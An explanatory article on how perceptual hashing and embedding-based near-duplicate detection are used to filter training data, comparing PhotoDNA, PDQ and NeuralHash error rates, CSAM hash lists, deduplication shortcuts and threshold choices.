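# How reliable are perceptual hashing and near-duplicate detection for controlling AI training data?

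## What matching tools do in a training set

Perceptual hashing and near-duplicate detection are techniques for checking whether two images are versions of the same picture. A perceptual hash function turns an image into a short code, or fingerprint, that stays much the same when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits the image. Near-duplicate detection is a broader term for any method of finding altered copies, including methods that use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each image. Online services have long used perceptual hashes to stop people from re-uploading child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI developers now apply these and newer related tools to training sets, the collections of images and text from which a model learns.

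These training sets are too big for anyone to look through. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, reports more than a billion images in the training data for the company's FLUX 3 model. At that size, any promise a developer makes about the contents depends on automatic filters, and matching is one of the main ones.

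### Four jobs

Matching tools are best known for removing banned images from training sets. A specialist body confirms that an image is CSAM and adds its fingerprint to a database called a hash list. The developer then computes fingerprints for the training images and drops any that match. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that keeps such a list, to filter known CSAM out of the company's training data. Other developers have also committed to safeguarding their training sets from CSAM, and Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, follows up on that commitment in its *Annual Progress Report* (2025).

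Hash matching finds only known material, which is already on a hash list, so it cannot be expected to find a newly made abuse image. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), writing as the IWF's chief technology officer, therefore lists the detection of previously unknown imagery as a separate tool.

Developers also use matching to reduce repetition. Sets assembled from many sources contain repeats because popular pictures appear in many places on the web and public datasets borrow from one another. These repeats waste computation and bias the model towards whatever recurs. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 200 public datasets to build a corpus of 17 million images for models that work with both pictures and text. It merged three overlapping variants of one dataset, all in common circulation. When a tool finds a group of copies, developers usually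 keep one. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which presents data for training safety filters, keeps the highest-quality image in each group.

Test questions can also leak into the training data. If a model has trained on items from a benchmark, the fixed set of test items used to measure it, its score partly reflects memory. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which introduces a Vietnamese model for matching images with text, reports a large overlap. Before testing, the model's developers compared the images of a benchmark called KTVIC with their training set and classed 401 of the 558 test images (71.9%) as near-duplicates of training images. They removed these images from the test and left the training set unchanged. Because only 157 test images remained, they also tested on what was left of KTVIC's own training portion. The same check found no overlap with a second benchmark, which has 3,600 images. Wiedmann and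 colleagues compared their corpus with 66 benchmarks, flagged the training images that resembled test images and studied the effect of removing them. They released the corpus with those images still in it because a close resemblance does not prove that a test item has leaked.

The last use of matching tools is honouring requests for removal. Under the plan for *EmoScene* (2026), a dataset of emotionally expressive images, a person submits an image or its address, and the maintainers match it against their stored records and hashes and remove it from later versions. Submitting the image itself can help them find copies that came from other addresses. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt outs*, argued that rights holders cannot opt out "downstream" copies of their work. An instruction attached to a web address does not cover a copy at another address, and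 metadata inside a file is easily lost because many social media platforms strip it out.

Some proposals would therefore tie the opt-out to a fingerprint of the work. A speaker in a dialogue on the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes a public registry where creators would enter such fingerprints and AI companies would compare them with their data. The fingerprint is the International Standard Content Code, which, according to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, has been an ISO standard since 2024 and combines several codes, including one for the descriptive metadata and another for the content itself. Out-Law News reported on a study that found an EU-level registry of this kind could be useful, particularly where metadata is missing or unreliable.

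### How a fingerprint works

The oldest kind of fingerprint is the cryptographic hash. Functions such as MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 read the bytes of a file and compute a code that looks random. The same file always gives the same code, but the smallest change to the file gives an entirely different one. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, calls this the avalanche effect. Cryptographic hashes therefore find byte-identical files with a negligible error rate but are useless for finding anything else. If someone saves a JPEG again as a PNG, the image looks the same to a viewer, but nearly every byte of the file changes, so a search by MD5 will miss the new version.

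A perceptual hash function computes a hash from how an image looks on screen. Designs differ, but most use the same steps, and Ofcom gives an example simple enough to work through by hand.

The software first standardises the image by converting colour to grey and shrinking the picture to a fixed small size, which discards much of the detail that resizing and recompression would alter. Next it extracts features. In Ofcom's example, it lays a five-by-five grid over the picture and averages the brightness inside each square. It then writes a 25-bit code, with a 1 or a 0 for each square depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the overall average.

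Other functions use subtler features. The widely used open-source function pHash applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of broad and fine waves. It keeps 64 of the broad ones and records whether each one's weight is above or below the average. Compression mostly disturbs fine detail, so the broad pattern of light and dark and the code derived from it both survive.

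The software then compares the codes, usually by Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two codes differ. For example, an original photograph might have the 8-bit code 10110010 and a recompressed copy 10100011. These codes differ in the fourth and eighth positions, so the distance is 2. An unrelated photograph with the code 01100111 differs from the original in five positions. The operator sets a threshold, the largest distance that counts as a match. With a threshold of 2, the software matches the copy to the original but not the unrelated photograph.

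Eight bits are too few in practice because too many unrelated images would match by chance. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) likens comparing two unrelated images to tossing a coin for each bit, so on average half the bits should differ. Of the 256 possible 8-bit codes, 37 are within distance 2 of any given code (the code itself, 8 codes at distance 1 and 28 at distance 2), so about one unrelated image in seven would match at that threshold.

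Longer codes make chance matches much rarer. With 256-bit codes, two unrelated images should differ in about 128 bits. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, so a threshold of 30 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average, and chance matches would almost never happen.

People compose photographs in similar ways, though, and similar compositions give similar codes. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers linked to the Australian Federal Police, found some bias in the bits within particular collections. It gives the example of passport photographs, which all show a head and shoulders against a flat background. Calculations that assume random bits therefore give a best case, and the actual error rates can only be measured on real images.

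### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Three functions come up again and again in work on banned images.

PhotoDNA is the oldest of them. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College. Its hashes are 1,152 bits long, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Microsoft licenses it free to police and child-protection bodies but has never published the exact algorithm. Outside researchers have had to work with leaked code, which lets them compute hashes without seeing how the calculation works. McKeown and Buchanan describe PhotoDNA as the de facto standard for detecting CSAM, but they left it out of their comparison of hash functions on a million images because they could not readily obtain it.

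PDQ came from Facebook, now Meta, which released it in 2019 as open source. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, presented it as a way for smaller companies and non-profits to identify abusive content and to exchange hashes without exchanging the images. It descends from pHash and produces 256 bits. Its developers recommend a distance of 30 or less for a confident match, as Dalins and colleagues report. PDQ also computes a quality score for each image, because a nearly featureless picture, such as one that is mostly plain background, gives the function little to work with and is more likely to collide with something unrelated. (A collision is a pair of different items whose fingerprints are identical or fall within the threshold, by chance or by design.)

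Apple announced its NeuralHash function in 2021 as part of a plan to check users' photos on their own devices. It withdrew the plan after heavy criticism. NeuralHash's hashes are 96 bits long. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a function meant to give exactly the same hash to an image and to a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white version of it, so matching doesn't require measuring the distance between hashes. Apple published an outline of the design, and researchers have since extracted the working model from iPhone software.

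Unlike the other two, NeuralHash relies on machine learning. A neural network turns the image into an embedding, and a second stage reduces the embedding to bits. Each bit records which side of a fixed plane the embedding lies on. Many newer tools for cleaning training sets skip the second stage and compare the embeddings directly.

### Same picture or same subject

An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and its usefulness comes from training: the network has learned to put items that count as similar near each other. The common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b* it is

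cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

that is, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A threshold here is a minimum, whereas a threshold on Hamming distance is a maximum: raising it to 0.95 makes the test stricter, and raising a Hamming threshold from 10 to 30 makes the test looser.

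A network's training determines which images it treats as similar. Dataset builders often use both CLIP and SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection). CLIP was trained on images paired with captions. Photographs of two different golden retrievers on different lawns would suit the same caption, so CLIP tends to place them close together. SSCD was trained to recognise altered copies of an image and to keep other images apart. It should place the two dogs further apart, but keep a heavily cropped copy of either photograph close to its original. *MONET* (2026), a large open dataset for training image generators, uses SSCD's 512-number embeddings alongside pHash to catch larger edits that the hash misses.

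Perceptual hashes test whether two files contain the same picture, not whether two pictures show the same thing. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of one hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may well do so. Similar images with different content cause errors even in tools built to find copies. *MONET* shows two quotation images with the same portrait but different words, which both SSCD and pHash flagged as duplicates. It also shows graphics made from a common template, with entirely different data and titles, that SSCD scored at 0.91 and above. Removing such images is a loss when the aim is to teach a model to draw legible text. The developers of *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of freely licensed images, removed clear copies but kept pictures that were related but distinct, because freely licensed images are hard to obtain.

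The difference between finding a picture and finding a subject is clearest in removal requests. A hash or a copy-detection embedding suits a photographer who wants one photograph taken out. If a person wants every image of themselves taken out, matching one submitted photograph will find copies of that photograph but none of the others in which they appear. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) discusses this kind of request and lists finding all the relevant images among the significant technical challenges, partly because training sets are seldom organised by the people their contents relate to.

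### Two kinds of error

A matching tool can make two kinds of error. In a false match (or false positive), it marks two different items as the same. In a missed copy (or false negative), it fails to match two versions of the same item. False matches lower precision, the share of declared matches that are correct, and missed copies lower recall, the share of true copies that the tool finds.

In a hypothetical case, a developer checks 10,000 images against a hash list, and 100 of them are copies of listed images.

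| | Match declared | No match declared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a listed image | 80 | 20 (missed copies) | 100 |
| Different image | 40 (false matches) | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. A looser threshold would normally raise recall and lower precision.

Precision also depends on how rare the copies are. Suppose the same tool, with the same threshold, checks a million images that again include 100 copies. It should still find about 80 of them. But if it wrongly matches the same fraction of the other images as before, it will produce about 4,040 false matches, and precision will fall below 2%. Precision measured in a test where half the images were copies therefore can't be assumed to hold for a web-scale training set, where very few are.

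Searching for repeats also creates more chances for error, because it compares the images with each other. A million images make about 500 billion pairs, so even a tiny error rate per pair can produce many false matches.

How much each error matters depends on the job. In a scan for CSAM, a missed copy leaves an illegal image in the training data, while a false match only removes a harmless picture, unless someone reports it to the authorities without checking. In deduplication the balance is nearly the opposite, because a surviving duplicate does limited harm and a filter that matches too broadly throws away good data. In a benchmark check, a missed copy inflates the model's score. Ofcom says that an acceptable threshold depends on the use, so a threshold borrowed from another project may strike the wrong balance between missed copies and false matches.

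### Who keeps the hash lists

Most of the large CSAM hash lists belong to non-profit organisations. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) had a list of more than 5 million hashes around 2021, according to Ofcom. The IWF's list covered over a million images and videos at the end of 2021. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) runs Project Arachnid, whose list also includes harmful material below the criminal threshold. Thorn sells a tool called Safer, whose database reportedly has more than 32 million hashes, and Interpol has a database for specialist investigators. These sizes are several years old, and the lists may well overlap, so adding them together could count the same material more than once.

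Technology companies share similar lists of hashes for terrorist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. StopNCII, run by a British charity, lets adults hash their intimate images on their own devices and submit only the hashes. It uses PDQ for images and MD5 for videos, so it can recognise altered copies of an image but only exact copies of a video.

A developer needs permission to use a CSAM hash list. The list's keeper may charge a fee, set conditions, or not want to be associated with the company. Black Forest Labs obtained the IWF's list by becoming a member (IWF, 2025). The developer must also run the same hash function that produced the list, because a PDQ code can't be compared with a PhotoDNA code, even for the same image.

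The developer receives the hashes without the pictures. Ofcom observes that a hash list can be difficult or impossible to scrutinise where possessing the underlying files would be illegal, as it is for most AI companies in the case of CSAM. These companies cannot check whether an entry belongs on the list. They also cannot lawfully use the real images to test how many altered copies their threshold would miss, so they have to rely on tests with other pictures or on the few bodies that may hold the material. Sexton proposes human oversight and a means of redress to deal with false matches, but for this material the reviewer generally has to be outside the company.

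The same restriction makes it hard to move a list to a better hash function. If researchers find a serious weakness in the old function, there is no known way to convert its codes into those of the new one. Ofcom warns that the list's keeper would probably have to start a new list, and could lose the knowledge built up in the old one unless it had kept the original images, which is costly and in some cases potentially illegal.

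## Measuring how often perceptual hashes err

The best-known accuracy figure for a perceptual hash is PhotoDNA's false-match rate of at most one in 50 billion. An independent test presented at USENIX Security in 2026 found error rates that look millions of times higher. Much of the gap comes from counting different things. An error rate can refer to pairs of fingerprints, to images, or to the matches that reach a human reviewer, and the same tool can look almost perfect by one count and poor by another.

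### Where the 1-in-50-billion figure comes from

The figure appears in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), which reviews how online services look for CSAM in private messages. The report puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". The Commission's 2025 report of the same title repeats the estimate in nearly the same words. For this estimate, both cite only a written statement to the US Congress by PhotoDNA's co-developer, Hany Farid.

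Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, gave PhotoDNA "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" to contrast it with the AI classifiers that Facebook was then promoting. Farid's example was a system that told broccoli from marijuana with an average accuracy of 91%, which is about one error in ten. The testimony describes no test, gives no threshold or set of images, and does not specify whether the 50 billion are images or comparisons. The Commission turned this approximate expected rate into an upper limit and added the words "based on testing".

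The one-in-50-billion figure is older than PhotoDNA. In 2008, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set four requirements for any technology that would detect CSAM, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote from a 2018 article by Farid. The technology had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, correctly classify at least 99% of CSAM images, avoid extracting or sharing any identifiable image content, and wrongly classify an image as CSAM no more than once in 50 billion. The figure was originally a design target. Eleven years later it was presented as an expected rate, and European policy treated it as a test result.

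Farid has since called the target unrealistic, at least for the problem the industry first had in mind. On the SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), the interviewer read out the requirements and suggested that they had been set up to fail. Farid agreed, and said that the technology of 2008 could not meet even one of the requirements and that this was still true in 2021. But Farid also said that the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem. PhotoDNA has the narrower task of finding copies of known images, and the remark leaves open whether it meets the target for that task.

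Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions an even lower figure claimed in an NCMEC study, fewer than one false positive in a trillion, with under 2% of copies missed. Steinebach, who works at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, suspects that this figure mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. Most evaluations of PhotoDNA come from the organisations that use it, which have not published them.

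It is feasible to test the 1-in-50-billion figure. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate per comparison is below 1 in 50 billion would therefore take about 150 billion comparisons without a false match. Comparing every pair among 550,000 unrelated images would provide that many. McKeown and Buchanan used a million images, which would have been more than enough if they had been able to include PhotoDNA.

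### A test on 202,599 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, of KU Leuven in Belgium, tested both PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. They mainly used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, along with photographs without people from a collection called PASS. They chose faces partly to approximate the functions' intended use and partly because people keep so many photographs of faces on their phones. To test the functions on degraded images, they made four more versions of the face collection with different amounts of blur.

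They hashed the images in each set, looked for pairs with matching hashes, and judged by eye whether the pictures in each pair looked the same. They counted a pair as a false match only if the pictures were clearly different. Nobody had altered an image to force a match, so these false matches were accidental.

For NeuralHash, they counted a match only when two 96-bit codes were identical. PhotoDNA needs a distance. According to Steinebach, its hash probably comes from shrinking a grey version of the picture, dividing it into 36 overlapping blocks and recording the changes of brightness in four directions within each block. That gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits. The distance between two hashes *x* and *y* is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, extended to 144 dimensions:

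d(*x*, *y*) = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₁₄₄ − *y*₁₄₄)²].

For example, if every number in one hash differed from its counterpart by 12.5, the distance would be 12 × 12.5, or 150. Microsoft has published neither its distance measure nor its threshold. The Leuven researchers reported results at 150 and 175, the two ends of a range that earlier studies recommended.

| Function and images | False matches | Images involved | Reported share of copies missed |
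|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 12 | 24 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, light blur | 12 | 25 | 65.9% |
| NeuralHash, blur on the face only | 6 | 12 | 77.3% |
| NeuralHash, medium blur | 126 | 260 | 57.9% |
| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 270 | 588 | 47.3% |
| PhotoDNA, unblurred faces, distance 150 | 1 | 2 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, unblurred faces, distance 175 | 32 | 64 | 17.8% |
| Either function, images without people | 0 | 0 | not reported |

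A hash function can pass a test on landscapes and objects and still wrongly match different portraits, which is the most useful finding for anyone planning a scan. PhotoDNA's closest false match on the faces was at a distance of 144, and false matches rose so steeply beyond 225 that the researchers stopped counting there.

They also worked out why faces cause trouble, using NeuralHash as the example. In a good 96-bit hash, each bit should be 1 about half the time. On images without people, every bit was 1 for 35% to 65% of images. On unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred faces, 61 did. Bits were also more often correlated on faces. Two independent bits should agree about half the time, but 14% of bit pairs on unblurred faces agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time. The share was 0.2% on images without people and 48% on heavily blurred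 faces.

A bit that is nearly always 1, or nearly always the same as its neighbour, barely helps distinguish two images, so a face's 96-bit hash works like a much shorter one. With ideal 96-bit hashes, one would expect the first chance collision after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images, but on unblurred faces the first false match came after about 70,000. Dalins and colleagues had suspected the same weakness in PDQ when they warned about passport photographs.

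Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results, acknowledged the problems and told the researchers it was looking into solutions. Microsoft began discussions with them. The PhotoDNA tests relied on leaked code, but the researchers say the results hold for the version now in use. They also tested a newer NeuralHash model that Apple had put on its Macs, which again produced 12 false matches on unblurred faces and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones.

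### One false match in 20 billion comparisons

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that both functions fail the 2008 requirements. They report false positive rates from one in a thousand to more than one in ten, depending on the images and the size of the collection, rather than 1 in 50 billion. For PhotoDNA at the stricter threshold, the conclusion that it fails depends heavily on what the rate measures.

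A set of *N* images contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 different pairs, or about 20.5 billion for 202,599 images. PhotoDNA produced one false match among these pairs at a distance threshold of 150, a rate of about 1 in 20 billion per comparison. That is only two and a half times the older figure of 1 in 50 billion. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 50 billion, a test of this size would still produce at least one false match about a third of the time. The result at this threshold is therefore consistent with the claim, if the claim refers to a rate per comparison.

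However, under a standard calculation for rare events, a single false match is compatible with a false-match rate anywhere from about 1 in 4 billion to 1 in 800 billion. Even that range is approximate, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent although each image appears in more than 200,000 of them. For images without people, zero false matches in about 20 billion pairs only suggests a rate below roughly 1 in 7 billion, which is not low enough to support the claim.

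The result is clearer at the looser threshold of 175, where the 32 false matches amount to about 1 in 640 million comparisons, nearly 80 times the claimed rate. On the same photographs, PhotoDNA roughly met the claimed rate at a threshold of 150. Any statement of its accuracy is therefore incomplete without the threshold, and neither Farid's testimony nor the Commission's documents give one.

The study's much higher percentages come from extrapolating to larger collections. The researchers asked how many bits an ideal hash function would need in order to collide as often as the real one did. For PhotoDNA at 150 the answer was 34.2 bits, and at 175 it was 29.2. They then used these effective lengths to predict what would happen in sets of up to 100 million images. Their formula for the number of images that falsely share a fingerprint with at least one other is

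*q* = *N* × [1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of images and *n* the effective length. For 100 million images the predicted share, *q*/*N*, is 0.51% at a distance of 150 and 16.1% at 175.

The model gives the same rate as the simple count of pairs. With an effective length of 34.2 bits, two unrelated images match once in 2³⁴·² comparisons, or about 20 billion. (A rate of 1 in 50 billion would correspond to 35.5 bits.) The share reaches 0.51% because each image is compared with nearly 100 million others, and 100 million divided by 20 billion is half a percent.

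That calculation applies to deduplication, but not to scanning a training set against a hash list. Deduplication compares every image with every other, so the share of false matches grows with the collection. A scan compares each image only with the entries on the list. If the list has a million entries, the expected share of images falsely matched at a distance of 150 is 0.005%, or one in 20,000, whether the developer scans a million images or 5 billion.

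The wording of the original requirement is still a problem for PhotoDNA's defenders. It limits how often the technology may "misclassify an image", which most naturally means a rate per image scanned. Then a list of a million entries would require an error rate of 1 in 50 million billion per comparison, and one false match in 20,000 images would be 2.5 million times the limit. The Leuven researchers are right that PhotoDNA falls far short if the limit applies to each image, but they have not shown that it falls short at 150 if the limit applies to each comparison.

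### Three rates and what they predict

Three different rates can all go by the name "false positive rate".

| Rate | False matches divided by | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Per comparison | Pairs of fingerprints compared | The function, the threshold and the kind of picture |
| Per image scanned | Images checked | The rate per comparison and the length of the list |
| Per flag raised | All matches the tool declares | The rate per image and how common true copies are |

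The rate per comparison is the best one for testing a function, because it does not change with the size of the job. To find out what it means for a particular scan, multiply:

expected false matches = images scanned × entries on the list × false-match rate per comparison.

Suppose a developer scans 5 billion images against a list of a million fingerprints. At a rate of 5 in 100 billion, which is 1 in 20 billion, the calculation is

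5,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 0.00000000005 = 250,000.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it rests on a single false match between two photographs of faces. The uncertainty around that one event means the estimate could be anywhere from about 6,000 to 1.4 million. A web collection also contains many pictures that look nothing like portraits, which should lower the number. Still, a rate that sounds negligible may produce many false matches in a scan this large. If PhotoDNA achieved a rate of 1 in 50 billion per comparison, the same scan would produce 100,000 false matches. At the rate measured for a distance of 175, it would produce nearly 8 million.

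The effect of false matches depends on how the developer uses the results. Deleting 250,000 harmless images from 5 billion removes one in every 20,000, which will hardly affect a model. But the number of matches would be almost useless for estimating how much banned material the set contained. If the set also contained 1,000 copies of listed images and the tool found 800 of them, it would report 250,800 matches, and more than 99% of them would be wrong.

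Deduplication needs a much lower false-match rate from the same function because it compares every image with every other. Five billion images make about 12.5 billion billion pairs, so a rate of 1 in 20 billion would yield more than 600 million false pairs, or an average of one false partner for every four images. A threshold that works for a hash list can therefore be much too loose for deduplicating a collection this large.

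### What online services report

The error rates that operators publish are mostly closest to the rate per flag. For the European Commission's 2025 review, Google counted the items that its hash matching flagged but human reviewers did not confirm. There were 18 out of 1,576 in 2023 (1.14%) and 10 out of 1,834 in 2024 (0.54%). Meta counted the decisions it reversed after users appealed. It restored about 11,600 of 3.6 million items in 2023 (0.32%) and 1,800 of 1.5 million in 2024 (0.12%).

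Meta's method can miss errors that nobody contests. In 2023 users appealed against decisions on about 254,500 items, a small part of the total, and Meta restored roughly one in 22 of those. Google's method avoids this problem because a reviewer checks flagged items whether or not anyone complains. However, a reviewer may reject a flag even when the tool correctly matched a listed image, because that image does not belong on the list. The European Commission's 2023 report gave as possible reasons for such rejections that there is no common set of hashes confirmed as illegal in the EU and that European and American law differ.

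None of these percentages can confirm or refute a rate per comparison. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel nevertheless describe Meta's 0.12% as in line with their own estimates of the share of images in a growing collection that falsely match another image. The two figures have different denominators. The European Commission makes a similar mistake in its 2025 conclusions, discussing the fraction of flags that reviewers reject and the 1-in-50-billion figure as if they measured the same rate. Apple's promise of less than one error in a trillion used another unit, the user account per year.

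The operators' figures allow a rough check on the illustration above. Microsoft processed more than 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified just over 32,000 of them as CSAM, about one in 370,000. If its tools also wrongly flagged one item in 20,000, false flags would outnumber correct ones by about 18 to 1. Microsoft told the Commission that it lacked the data to calculate an error rate, so its actual ratio is unknown. At Google, though, correct flags outnumbered false ones by more than 80 to 1.

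Google did not report how many items it scanned. But if one in 20,000 had been falsely flagged, its 18 rejected items in 2023 would mean it scanned only about 360,000, while LinkedIn alone scanned more than 24 million images from the EU that year. Working systems probably do much better than the illustration suggests. They may use stricter thresholds, exact hashes such as MD5 or further automatic checks. The services all told the Commission that they combine several technologies, but they did not provide an error rate for each one. A developer who runs a single hash function over a training set, without those other safeguards, has no reason to expect Google's 1%.

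### How many copies the functions miss

The missed-copy rates in the Leuven study look worse than the false-match rates. At a distance of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the pairs that should have matched, and at 175 it missed 17.8%, although the 2008 requirements called for at least 99% correct. These rates need as much care as the false-match rates because they depend on what the researchers counted as a copy.

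Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at least 4,629 images in CelebA that were duplicates or looked very similar. Some were the same photograph, some were the same photograph with a different filter, and others were separate photographs of a person in a very close pose. For a developer who wants to remove copies of listed images, a hash function that does not match two separate photographs has not missed a copy. They do not give the number of pairs of each kind, so nobody can recalculate the rate for true copies from their results.

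The researchers also treated a match as correct when PhotoDNA matched two separate photographs in close poses. Under the stricter definition of a copy, it would be wrong. So their way of counting probably overstates how many copies PhotoDNA misses and understates how often it confuses different photographs.

The 64.7% NeuralHash figure for unblurred faces counts every pair whose codes differ, even by one bit. The researchers acknowledge that accepting nearly identical codes would find more copies, but they expect it would also sharply increase false matches. A developer who accepts such codes would therefore see a different balance of errors from the one in the study.

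Steinebach made the copies used to test PhotoDNA, so there was no doubt about which pairs should match. The test started with 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses, all reduced to the same size. Software then compressed each picture to various degrees, resized it or cropped it. Nearly half of the compressed copies were within a hash distance of 50 of their originals, about three quarters within 75, and about 90% within 100. PhotoDNA handled compression very well and cropping much less well.

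An earlier version of this work, from 2023, also reported better results on false matches, with Steinebach finding none below a distance of 200, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. The recommended range of 150 to 175 was based partly on that study and was supposed to avoid false matches while finding more than 99% of copies. The Leuven team found false matches within that range and far more missed copies.

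The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Recompressing a picture is a mild change, and a function that recognises 99% of recompressed pictures may well fail on two separate shots of the same face. Two thousand images also make only 2 million pairs, far too few to reveal an error that happens once in 20 billion. Steinebach also drew on a collection of 160,000 everyday photographs, but comparing all of them would involve fewer than 13 billion pairs. At one error per 20 billion pairs, that test would find no false match more than half the time. Everyday scenes also vary more in composition than frontal portraits do.

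Earlier tests of PDQ were also more favorable. The Leuven researchers cite Dalins and colleagues among those who found similar but less severe weaknesses in it. These results don't make PDQ the better function, because a distance of 30 out of PDQ's 256 bits and a distance of 150 between two PhotoDNA hashes are on different scales, and the tests used different pictures. A fair comparison would run both functions on the same images, with each threshold set to give the same rate of false matches, and count the copies each one misses.

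Tests on photos of celebrities and cheerleaders cannot show how these functions behave on a real hash list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM to help evaluate the functions independently, but had received no positive reply when they submitted their paper. They accept that error rates on the real material may be somewhat lower, since CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits and more than 70% of its images show white people. They suggest that organisations with access investigate the error rates themselves. Measuring false matches would be simple. The organisation that keeps a list could compare the list's fingerprints with those of a large public collection, have its analysts check the matches, and publish the number of errors, the number of comparisons and the threshold.

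## Choosing a similarity model and threshold for duplicate images

A scan for banned images works from a list, but in deduplication any image may be a copy of any other. The developer must choose a similarity model and a threshold for how alike two images have to be before removing one. Published tests agree fairly well on which models are best at finding copies. They help much less with thresholds, because a value that works on one collection can fail badly on another.

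### From embeddings to groups

Most large pipelines compute an embedding for every image, search for each image's nearest neighbours and select the pairs whose similarity passes the threshold. They then join those pairs into groups and keep one image from each group. *MONET* selects that image based on resolution and an automatic score for visual appeal.

Comparing every pair of images in a web-scale collection would take too long, so the search has to take shortcuts. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), a paper on HiDream.ai's image generator, describes a common one. The developers sorted their images into 16,000 clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. Copies that land in different clusters are never compared, however similar their embeddings are.

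Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SieveIVF*, tested another shortcut on data for Tencent's Hunyuan models. Their software searches the nearest clusters first and stops after eight in a row produce no match. On four sets of 10 million images, this was 4.1 to 7.6 times as fast as searching a fixed number of clusters and lost 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points of recall. On two public sets of 100 million items, it lost 1.43 to 2.29 points. These losses are small, but they add to the matches the embedding model misses.

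Shortcuts for comparing hashes can miss many matches. For *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) extracted 43.7 million pictures, ornaments and other visual elements from scanned books in Harvard's library. They gave each one a 144-bit perceptual hash and accepted a match at up to 16 differing bits. To save time, the software split each hash into six 24-bit bands and compared two images only if at least one band was identical. If 16 differing bits fall at random across the hash, only about a quarter of such pairs have an identical band. The software would never compare the rest, although they satisfy the threshold. It would compare every pair with five or fewer differing bits, because at least one of the six bands must then be identical.

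Grouping creates the opposite problem. If image A matches B and B matches C, the software usually puts all three in one group, even if A and C look quite different. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, gives the example of a continuous video. Each frame nearly duplicates the next, but the first and last may show different scenes.

If two images each have cosine similarity *s* to a third, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2*s*² − 1. At the Harvard project's embedding threshold of 0.86, that minimum is 0.48, and the group can drift further with each added link in the chain. The project's two largest groups contained 824,599 decorative items and 418,436 barcodes. The search returned at most 30 neighbours per image, so most members of these groups could only have been linked to each other through other images.

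### Copy detectors and general models

Mendez and colleagues chose their embedding model by testing several on 376 images they had sorted into 70 groups of near-duplicates. They converted the images to greyscale and gave each model the threshold that produced its best F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). SSCD, the copy-detection model, did better than models such as OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from images and their captions, and had the best score overall.

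| Model | Precision | Recall | Best threshold on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 0.93 | 0.82 | similarity 0.83 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.72 | 0.76 | similarity 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.75 | 0.58 | similarity 0.96 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.54 | 0.66 | similarity 0.96 |
| pHash, 256 bits | 0.81 | 0.65 | distance 82 |
| pHash, 64 bits | 0.77 | 0.44 | distance 14 |

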